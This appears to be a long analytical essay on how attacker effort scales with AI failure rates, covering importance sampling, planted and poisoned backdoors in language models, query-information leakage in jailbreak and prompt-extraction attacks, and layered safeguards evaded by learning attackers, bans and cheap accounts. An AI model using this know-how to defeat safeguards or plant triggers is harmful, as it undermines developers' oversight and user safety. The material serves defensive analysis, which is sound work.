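Testers can measure rates far below 1/n with *importance sampling*. They draw messages from a distribution Q in which failures are more common than in the benign distribution P, then correct for the difference by counting each failing message x as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure and each safe message as zero. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of p, as long as Q can produce every message that can fail.

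If Q makes every failing message 1,000 times as common as it is in ordinary traffic, the tester sees 1,000 times as many failures, counts each as a thousandth of a failure, and needs about a thousandth as many samples. An attacker who sent messages from Q would also succeed 1,000 times as often.

The ideal Q contains only failing messages, in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic. Every sample then has weight p, so one sample gives the exact answer. Of all the distributions that guarantee an attacker success, this Q also has the smallest KL divergence from ordinary traffic. To get near it, a tester has to find out which messages fail, and a tester who finds none gets an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding attacks can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights. Training a model to lower such an estimate is, in effect, adversarial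 training.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed request. They changed the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the estimate for the change. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires white-box access.

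The researchers used their method to find out how much a request's wording matters. They had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the rewordings more effective as attacks. On one request, the model Phi-4's failure rate rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Someone who repeated the original would need about a million tries on average, while someone who went through the 25 rewordings in turn would need at most about 130. The lowest estimated failure rates are hard to check, because the researchers compared their method with plain samples of 10,000 replies, which are too small to measure rates below 1 in 10,000 reliably.

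### Estimating a failure without finding one

Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that wants to estimate failure rates even when nobody can find a failure. They compared importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to a model's activations on random inputs and uses it to estimate how often rarer activations occur.

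Their test used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. A model "failed" when its most likely next token was one particular target token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

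The best extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. If the parts are independent and matter equally, the method needs about 1/√p samples to estimate a failure rate of p. For a failure rate of one in a billion, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion.

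Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a penalty that is zero for an exact answer, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average penalties were:

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token (stands in for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
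| Extrapolation by recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, choosing each input token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, changing one token at a time | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better on average. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, because the two parts of an activation are not really independent.

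However, importance sampling would be useless for some failures, even ones whose probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for the probability of that hash.

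ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives this as the reason ARC prefers activation extrapolation despite its worse results. A developer could train a model to lower the estimate, and so might remove failures that no attacker or tester had found. The experiments are far from that because they concern single tokens, which a simple filter could block, while the failures that worry ARC involve long replies or actions.

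Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and got less favourable results for importance sampling, whose estimates for the rarest tokens often collapsed to zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a tester of a real system would not have. Parulekar and Liu left out this adjustment and used a penalty that stays finite for an estimate of zero. The best method then depended on which errors were penalised more. Recombining activations tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, so it did well when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, Parulekar and Liu's own new method was best on two of the models and about level with recombination on the third.

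Parulekar and Liu's method uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion failure can be split into nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. At each step, the tester keeps the samples closest to failing, makes varied copies of them and discards the rest. If every step needs the same number of samples, the total effort is proportional to the number of steps, and therefore to the surprise. This is the linear growth that Kirchner predicted. The method needs a score that shows how close each sample is to failing, and an attacker with such a score could follow the same steps. However, Parulekar and Liu split activations instead of messages, so their method does not give an attacker a message to send.

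A good score for partly written replies can be as hard to find as the failure itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes that the ideal score is the probability that the reply will end in failure. Before the first word, this probability is p, so a tester who could calculate the score would already know p. Training a model to produce failures is also hard, because ordinary sampling supplies only about one example in every 1/p runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of training another, and regularly shift effort towards the partial replies that look most likely to fail.

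### Any flaw or one particular flaw

An attacker can use any flaw, but a defender has to find that same flaw to stop the attack. In a 2001 example quoted in Cybersecurity Wiki's *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, has 1,000 hours a year for testing, while Brian, who defends it, has the benefit of 10 million.

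Testing turns up one of the bugs about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 in that time and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's bug, but the numbers in the example give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes Brian's position even worse. He has 10,000 times Paddy's resources but would need 69 years for a 50% chance of finding Paddy's bug. In general, if there are N equally rare flaws, finding any one of them takes 1/N of the effort of finding a particular one.

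Anderson considered three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy would need just 100 helpers to offset that. A single fix might remove many bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of programming mistakes. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough that they could find every bug in it, though Anderson did not expect this to happen soon.

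Brian's position is so bad partly because all the bugs are equally rare. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes a model in which some bugs are easier to find than others, and testers find and remove the easy ones first. After t hours of testing, new failures appear at a rate of about K/t per hour over a wide range of t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Testing for ten times as long therefore makes failures ten times rarer, and a blind attacker has to work ten times as hard.

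If K is 10 and Brian has tested for 10 million hours, Paddy has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a new bug in a year, assuming they test in the same way. Anderson notes that a tester can quickly find several bugs in software that seemed very reliable to another tester, so Paddy could do much better by looking where Brian has not.

The K/t rule also implies that each further flaw takes more testing to find than the last. Summed over time, discoveries grow as K ln t, so each new flaw multiplies the total testing required by the same factor. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, reported this pattern for programs that test software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time, but the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of new flaws to be found in a fixed time. If each doubling of the search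 yields one more flaw, ten more flaws take about 1,000 times as much searching. At that rate, an attacker who starts after the defender has fixed everything found so far, and who searches in the same way, must do as much testing as the defender has already done to find one new flaw.

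## Knowledge: why equally rare failures can differ enormously in cost

The number of tries a blind attacker needs depends only on how rare the failure is. An attacker who knows something about the failure set, or learns about it along the way, may need far fewer tries to find an equally rare failure.

Suppose a program misbehaves only when someone types a secret string of 40 bits, or five 8-bit characters. If ordinary users type strings at random, the failure rate is 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and the surprise is 27.7 nats. An employee who knows the string can cause the failure on the first try. A stranger who learns from each try only whether the whole string was right needs about 2³⁹ tries on average, or 550 billion. But a stranger who can enter one character at a time, and learns after each whether it was right, needs only about 128 tries per character, or 640 in total.

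| Attacker | Average number of tries | Bits learned per try | Effect of making the string one character longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the string | 1 | none needed | none |
| Learns only whether the whole string was right | 550 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 256 times as many tries |
| Learns whether each character was right | 640 | 0.06 | 128 more tries |
| Learns which half of the remaining strings contains the right one | 40 | 1 | 8 more tries |

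An extra character makes the failure 256 times rarer for everyone. The employee's effort doesn't change, but the effort of the stranger who hears only yes or no grows in proportion to 1/p. Only the last two attackers show the linear growth that Kirchner predicted. The failure rate measures how surprising the failure is to someone who expects ordinary use, but an attacker's effort depends on how surprising it is to the attacker and how quickly the replies reduce that surprise.

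Tenex, an early operating system, accidentally gave people guessing a password feedback on each character. It compared the guess with the correct password one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake. As Lampson (1983) explains in *Hints for Computer System Design*, an unrelated feature of the system's memory let users find out how far the comparison had got. For a password of n characters, with 128 possibilities for each, this cut the average number of guesses from 128ⁿ/2 to 64n. With eight characters, the average fell from 36 quadrillion to 512. Tenex also imposed a three-second wait after each wrong password, so a search without feedback would have taken more than three billion years, and the search with feedback less than half an hour.

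### Failures that only a key can cause

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a backdoor can be easy to trigger for whoever planted it and as hard for anyone else as breaking the underlying cryptography. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a check for a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. It can then sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing a few insignificant digits of their applications.

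An attacker who has the key can cause the failure by slightly changing any application. No feasible amount of querying will let an attacker without the key find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help, because each new application needs a new signature. The 40-bit string is a much weaker secret, since anyone who sees it once can use it.

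The example also shows that the attacker's effort depends on whether it is measured by the size of the change or the number of queries. Every application is very close to one that triggers the backdoor, so the change needed is tiny. But without the key, finding it would take more queries than any attacker could make. The failures are also so rare among ordinary applications that the bank's accuracy tests will not find them.

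Someone who could read the model's weights might notice the signature check, but that would not let them forge a signature. For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from people who can read all the weights and training data. The company trains the model exactly as the bank specified and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor hidden in several layers of a network and proves that detecting it is as hard as a statistical problem called Sparse PCA. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models. These proofs assume that certain computations are infeasible. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

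A bank that tests its model thoroughly and finds no failures has therefore learned little about how much effort someone with a backdoor key would need to cause one. This is true whether the bank tests the model's accuracy or checks if small changes to an input make it fail. For any training method that produces perfectly robust models, an undetectable backdoor would produce a model that looks the same but has a failure close to every input.

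### Triggers learned from examples

Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers alter the model itself or the random numbers used to create it. Most backdoors that researchers have studied come from *poisoning*, in which the attacker adds examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the examples' labels cannot create the same gap. The backdoor works only if the model learns from examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

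Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 examples of triggers, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, compared with 85% to 93% for the defender's models. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the attacked models and the defender's models were about 50% accurate, no better than chance. The attacked models had classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

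The proof gives the defender labelled examples of the trigger, but getting those examples may be the hard part. For the 40-bit string, finding even one example means finding the string itself. Kaneko therefore also had the defender collect examples with a tool that searches a model's internals for likely triggers. The triggers consisted of up to ten pieces of text that had to appear together. With one or two pieces, the defender needed no more examples than when the labels came from the attacker's own rule. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

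### Defences against people who have the key

A company might not need to find a trigger if it can recognise one when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker starts with a model, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the model so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender is given either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it is.

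The defender collects the model's answers to a sample of ordinary inputs and uses them to predict its answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer. This works because the backdoor is rare, so the samples seldom include an altered answer.

If the defender has unlimited computation, its chance of being wrong is at most proportional to ε times the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that models of the given kind can label in every possible way. Making the altered answers a thousand times rarer therefore lowers this limit by the same factor. Here rarity is a disadvantage even for an attacker who knows the trigger and the defender's method.

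Defending against a backdoor can require too much computation to be practical. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any kind of model that can be learned efficiently from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs in general, because an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that the defender can't learn anything about the backdoor from its code. The trigger also has to be random, because attackers who chose their own could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

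*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without looking for them. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some n but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the most common final result over many values of u is almost certainly correct.

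Knowing exactly which sums the program gets wrong doesn't help an attacker, because the program never receives the sum the attacker chose. For models, the method uses queries that each look like an ordinary random input, so each fails only at about the ordinary rate. In Anderson and Needham's terms, this turns Satan's computer, where an adversary picks the failures, back into Murphy's, where they happen by chance. But the method works only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree, and a chatbot's replies have no known structure of this kind.

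### Information in each reply

Most people who attack a chatbot have no key, but they learn something from its replies. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on the information in each reply. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract the hidden instructions a developer had given the model, to get harmful replies, or to recover text that the researchers had trained the model to forget.

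Some attackers used the replies to adapt their queries, while the others kept rewording the request without using the replies. All had a limit of 2,000 queries. The attackers saw either the reply alone or the reply with the probabilities the model gave to its words, its written reasoning, or both. Kaneko and Baldwin then used a separate neural network to estimate, in bits per query, the *mutual information* between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded.

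If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attackers, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03, so twice the leak meant about half the queries. For non-adaptive attackers, the average slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26. Those attackers didn't use the extra information, so it had little effect on how many queries they needed.

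Attackers who saw only the replies needed about a thousand queries. Adding word probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and adding the written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Showing users the model's reasoning may therefore greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs without making failures more common in ordinary use. When Kaneko and Baldwin made the models' word choices less random, the models leaked less information and attackers needed more queries, but the slope stayed close to −1.

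It is not entirely clear what the leak measures, because Kaneko and Baldwin judged success from the model's reply. If the attacker sees the same reply that was judged, that reply completely determines the success label. The true leak is then the entropy of the label, which depends only on how often attempts succeed, so extra signals cannot add to it.

A more successful attack would then show a larger leak and need fewer queries, even if the attacker learned nothing. For instance, raising the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the entropy about sevenfold and cuts the average number of tries tenfold. This can't be the whole explanation, since the non-adaptive attackers did not show the same pattern, but it does make the slopes weaker evidence about the value of information than they appear.

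### An error in the theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem about an attacker who wants to learn some hidden property of the model. If one reply leaks at most I bits about the property, the theorem gives the minimum number of queries needed to get the answer with an error probability of at most ε as

N ≥ log₂(1/ε)/I.

The formula can't be right in general. Suppose the property is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and a single reply reveals it without noise. Then I is 1 bit, and one query is enough to rule out error. But the formula requires at least ten queries for an error probability of 1 in 1,000, and at least twenty for 1 in a million.

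The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a guess can be when some information is missing. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, it gives

N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε),

where h is the function from the house deals, now measured in bits. The right-hand side never exceeds 1 bit, however small ε is. The proof notes that h(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε) and concludes that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But putting a larger number in place of h(ε) only weakens the inequality, to N × I ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε), which is trivial because the right-hand side is negative for any ε below one half.

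Fano's inequality gives a useful bound when the property has many possible values. With K equally likely values, the attacker needs at least ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I queries, as Kaneko and Baldwin also derive. For the 40-bit string and an error of 1%, this is 38.6/I. Nearly all of the 38.6 comes from the length of the secret, and the required accuracy hardly affects it.

For adaptive attackers, I has to be the largest leak at any stage of the attack, because a later reply can leak more than any first reply. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) defines it this way. The resulting bound can be very loose. Once a stranger has narrowed the 40-bit string down to two candidates, a yes-or-no reply leaks a full bit. I is therefore one bit and the bound is only 39 queries, although the stranger needs about 550 billion in total.

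A logarithm of 1/ε does appear when each reply is a weak and noisy signal. Suppose the signal averages 0.1 if the answer is yes and −0.1 if it is no, with noise of standard deviation 1. The formula in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses* (2019) implies that an attacker needs at least 225 replies on average for an error of 1% and about 690 for one in a million. The number of replies only triples when the error becomes 10,000 times smaller. Even here, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives roughly 2,760 replies for an error of one in a million, about four times too many, because the leak in bits is smaller than the KL divergence that determines how fast the evidence builds up.

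Naghshvar and Javidi's more general bound has two main terms. The first is the attacker's initial uncertainty divided by the most information a single reply can leak. The second is the logarithm of the required reliability divided by the largest KL divergence between the reply distributions that competing answers would produce. For the second term, they assume that no single reply can settle the question, so that term does not apply to the noiseless example.

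The error doesn't affect the measured slopes. A fixed ε moves the predicted line up or down but leaves its slope at −1, and the correct version of Fano's inequality also has I in the denominator.

### From learning a fact to causing a failure

The theorem doesn't show how effort grows as failures become rarer, because it doesn't involve the failure rate p. Its ε is the chance that the attacker reaches a wrong conclusion. Learning a fact about a model is also different from making the model fail. Someone with a complete copy of Wu and Hilton's hashing model has no hidden facts to learn, but still can't find an input that gives a particular hash.

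The two problems coincide if the hidden fact is *which* input fails. Suppose there are 1/p equally plausible inputs and exactly one of them fails. The attacker lacks log₂(1/p) bits of information, which is the surprise of the failure. If each reply supplies I bits on average, finding the input takes about log₂(1/p)/I queries.

Making failures a thousand times rarer adds about ten queries to the attacker's work if each reply gives the attacker a full bit of information about where the failures are, but it multiplies the work by about a thousand if each reply shows only whether a single input failed.

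### What an attacker may know

White-box access can remove nearly all of the attacker's work or none of it. If the program with the 40-bit string stores it openly, anyone who reads the code needs only one try. If it stores a scrambled version that nobody can reverse, the attacker still needs about 550 billion guesses, but can check them on another computer. At a million guesses a second, this takes about six days, while typing one guess a second into the program would take 17,000 years. If the program checks a digital signature instead, reading the code doesn't help.

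An attacker may also have a similar model to practise on. Suppose 1 in 50 of the failures found on the practice model also work on the target. The attacker then needs about 50 queries to the target, whether the target's failure rate is one in a million or one in a billion. The attacker may need far more queries to the practice model, and these take computation, but the target's owner doesn't see them. A randomly chosen secret prevents such practice because each copy of the system can have a different secret.

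Useful feedback can turn exponential growth in attacker effort into linear growth, as it did in the attack on Tenex. Companies that stack several defences can give attackers this feedback by revealing which one blocked a message. Yes-or-no replies can be enough for a clever attack, as in the tampering theorem of Etesami and colleagues, but that attack's running time still grows with 1/p.

Feedback helps attackers most when they can adapt to it, as in the earlier example of the secret list of heads and tails. The advantage of adapting is smaller when the signals are weak and noisy. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) shows that effort grows with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer whether or not the tester adapts, and that adapting changes only the constant multiplying that logarithm.

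A defence can also become useless if the attacker knows how it works. One defence that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed adds random noise to each input before the model processes it, which disrupts a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise when planting the backdoor can design it to survive. The defence of Christiano and colleagues is safer in this respect because their proof assumes that the attacker knows the method.

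Finally, some attackers will accept any failure, while others need a particular one. This matters a lot for blind attackers, such as Paddy in Anderson's example, but much less for attackers who learn a lot from each reply. Suppose 1,000 accounts each have their own 40-bit string, and each guess counts against all of them. A blind attacker needs about 500 times fewer guesses if any account will do. If the attacker learns a full bit from every reply, accepting any account saves only about ten of the 40 queries.

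## Layers: when added defences multiply the attacker's work and when they only add to it

Companies usually protect a chatbot with several layers of defence. They train it to refuse harmful requests, check each message before the chatbot reads it, and check each reply before the user sees it. Security engineers call this *defence in depth*, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer. If five layers each fail on one attack in ten, independently of one another, only 1 attack in 100,000 gets past all five.

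An attacker won't necessarily need 100,000 tries, though. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) compares attackers who learn nothing from a failed attempt with attackers who learn which defence stopped them. The paper is about computer networks, but the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's safeguards.

### Multiplying and adding

Suppose a system has n layers and each fails with probability p on any attempt. An attacker who must beat them all at once, and learns nothing from failure, succeeds with probability pⁿ per attempt and so needs 1/pⁿ attempts on average. Each extra layer multiplies the work by 1/p, so even weak layers together make a strong defence. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance that any of five attempts succeeds at about 1 in 1,000. With 27 such layers, the same would hold for 5 million attempts.

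Now suppose the attacker finds out which layer stopped an attempt, keeps trying until that layer fails, and can then beat it every time. Each layer costs an average of (1−p)/p failed attempts, and the whole stack costs

n(1−p)/p.

With five layers and p = 0.1, the learning attacker makes 45 failed attempts, compared with 100,000 for the blind attacker. A sixth layer adds nine attempts for the learning attacker and 900,000 for the blind one. The gap arises for the same reason that guessing a secret string whole takes more attempts than guessing it one character at a time.

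For a learning attacker, the cost depends on how the defender built the stack as well as on how rarely it fails. All the stacks in this table have a failure rate of about one in a million:

| Layers | Failure rate of each layer | Average attempts, blind attacker | Average failed attempts, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 999,999 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,998 |
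| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 297 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 1 million | 54 |
| 20 | about 1 in 2 | 1 million | 20 |

Adding layers of the same quality makes the attacker's effort grow linearly, as Kirchner predicted, because each layer adds the same number of nats and the same number of attempts. But if a single layer is made ten times as reliable, even an attacker who learns needs about ten times as many attempts on that layer.

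Lohn assumes that every layer has the same failure rate, which is cautious. A learning attacker makes 98 failed attempts getting past two layers that each fail 2% of the time, but 131 if one layer fails 1% of the time and the other 3%.

Some real attackers learn this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a group that used AI to find out when security products had flagged its malware, and then to rebuild it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that researchers have also defeated AI safeguards in published work by attacking one layer at a time.

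### Detection

Lohn then gives the defender a chance d of detecting the attacker at each failed attempt. After a detection, the defender removes the attacker and repairs every layer, so the attacker has to start over.

By Lohn's formula, an attacker who needs n(1−p)/p failed attempts stays unseen throughout with probability

(1−d)^(n(1−p)/p) ≈ e^(−nd/p),

where the approximation holds for small p and d. If N attackers each run one such campaign, about N e^(−nd/p) of them succeed. The defender needs this number to be well below one, so its logarithm, ln N − nd/p, must be well below zero. Lohn states the condition as

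nd/p − ln N > 1,

and adds that in practice the left-hand side should be a few units larger.

Only the logarithm of the number of attackers matters, so 100,000 attackers account for only 11.5. If p and d are both 5%, nd/p equals n, and 15 layers give 15 − 11.5 = 3.5. Without the approximation, each attacker must make 285 failed attempts and has a 1 in 2.2 million chance of making them all unseen. The chance that any of the 100,000 succeeds is therefore 4.4%.

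This figure is far too low, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some attackers are lucky and need fewer, and they are the ones most likely to get through unseen. To allow for luck, consider a single layer. Each attempt beats it with probability p, or fails and leads to detection with probability (1−p)d, or fails unseen, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of beating the layer before detection is therefore

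q = p/(p + d(1−p)).

In Lohn's example q is 51%, and the chance of beating all 15 layers is q¹⁵, or 1 in 22,400. That is about 100 times the chance Lohn's formula gives. Of 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. To bring that chance below 5%, the defender needs 22 layers, not 15.

Lohn's main conclusion survives the correction, because qⁿ still falls exponentially as the number of layers grows. Detection followed by repair wipes out what the attacker has learned, so the attacker has to beat all the layers in a single run. With five layers and p = 0.1, the results are:

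| Chance of detection per failed attempt | Chance of beating one layer before detection | Average number of campaigns needed | Effect of a sixth layer on that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | none |
| 5% | 69% | 6.4 | 1.45 times as many |
| 10% | 53% | 25 | 1.9 times as many |
| 50% | 18% | 5,033 | 5.5 times as many |
| 100% | 10% | 100,000 | 10 times as many |

If the defender detects every failed attempt, q equals p and the learning attacker is no better off than the blind one.

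The correction also changes which improvements help most. Under Lohn's condition, doubling the number of layers, doubling the detection rate and halving p are equivalent. In the 15-layer example, allowing for luck, doubling the layers cuts the chance of a breach from 99% to 0.02%. Doubling the detection rate cuts it to 1.2%, and halving p cuts it to 0.9%.

### Repair and its absence

If the defender bans the attacker's account after a detection but leaves the layers unchanged, the attacker can open another account and continue from the same point. In the 15-layer example, the attacker still makes 285 failed attempts, and 5% of them lead to a ban, so the attacker needs about 14 new accounts. With full repair, the attacker would need an average of 22,400 campaigns. With bans alone, the attacker's work therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers.

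For an AI company, repair mostly means retraining. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that collects newly discovered jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), adds them to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. According to *Rapid Response* (2024), this works only if the company can find new jailbreaks and respond to them quickly, and if no single harmful reply is enough to cause serious damage. Retraining may block one version of an attack but miss its variations, in which case the attacker loses only part of what they learned.

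Lohn's exponential protection depends on repairing every flaw quickly, but repair can be slow. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports one researcher's claim that a method described in July for bypassing Anthropic's safeguards still worked in December.

Clymer and colleagues treat bans as adding to the attacker's work, in line with the arithmetic above. The developer in their paper tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds to their recorded time the hours a separate team needed to get a new account.

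### The price of a new identity

The cost of returning depends on how cheaply an attacker can get accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for attackers who want to cast N votes on a site that ranks chatbots, when each account may cast at most m:

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per vote).

The same formula applies to attempts on a chatbot. If each account is limited to ten attempts, the learning attacker needs five accounts to make 45 attempts, and the blind attacker needs 10,000 accounts to make 100,000. The limit increases the effort per attempt but doesn't change how the number of attempts grows.

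Identity checks can cost attackers less than defenders expect. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, studied systems that require something costly for each account, such as a phone number. If a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost

K⌈g/m⌉ + gc,

instead of g(K + c). Using published prices for phone verification, they found that estimates which charge every account for its own number overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Limiting how many accounts can share a number removes the discount, and costs nothing to honest users who have only one account.

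Well-funded groups can obtain large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI companies that were copying the abilities of its Claude models. That is slightly more than the 22,400 campaigns an attacker needs in the 15-layer example. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. The case doesn't show how well safeguards hold, because these companies wanted ordinary answers in bulk.

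Running many accounts also leaves traces. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which can let a defender ban a whole group at once. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) discusses defences that track each user's behaviour over time. Switching accounts defeats them, but it costs money and can look suspicious, so the paper suggests making disposable identities harder to get.

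Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic's July 2026 update). These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and don't include attackers who went unnoticed, so they can't be used to estimate d. Users appealed against 398,000 of the bans in the latest period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. A company that raises d by banning more readily will also ban more innocent people.

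Rate limits can also help by giving the defender more time to detect the attack. In a time-based version of Lohn's model, an attacker takes time τ to beat each layer, and the defender detects attackers at a constant rate λ. The attacker's chance of getting through n layers undetected is e^(−λτn). A limit that doubles τ squares this chance, turning 1 in 1,000 into 1 in a million. But an attacker can avoid a per-account limit by spreading the work over several accounts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a precedent from finance, where customers split transactions across days or accounts to stay below the $10,000 threshold at which banks had to report them.

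### Attackers who share what they find

Lohn assumes that attackers don't share their findings, because defenders might be listening and repair the layers. If attackers do share, much of the protection can disappear. In the 15-layer example, they could divide the layers among themselves. Each attacker has a 51% chance of beating one layer before detection, so about 29 attackers are enough, on average, to beat all 15. Another attacker can then use all the findings. This assumes that after each detection the defender repairs only what that attacker had broken. If the defender instead fixed every weakness anyone had found, sharing would help the attackers much less.

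Attackers do share their methods. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, reports that a hacker turned a method of bypassing Claude's restrictions into a commercial service, and that a community of cybercriminals began testing and distributing it. When jailbreaks are sold, defenders can buy them too. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

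Lohn's model leaves out one benefit to the defender. A repair made after detecting one attacker can stop others who rely on the same weakness. Even so, Lohn was more pessimistic by the end of the year. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which Lohn warned that defence in depth was breaking down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale.

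### Layers that fail together

All these calculations assume that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, all fail once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. They compared seven AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions under which they might fail.

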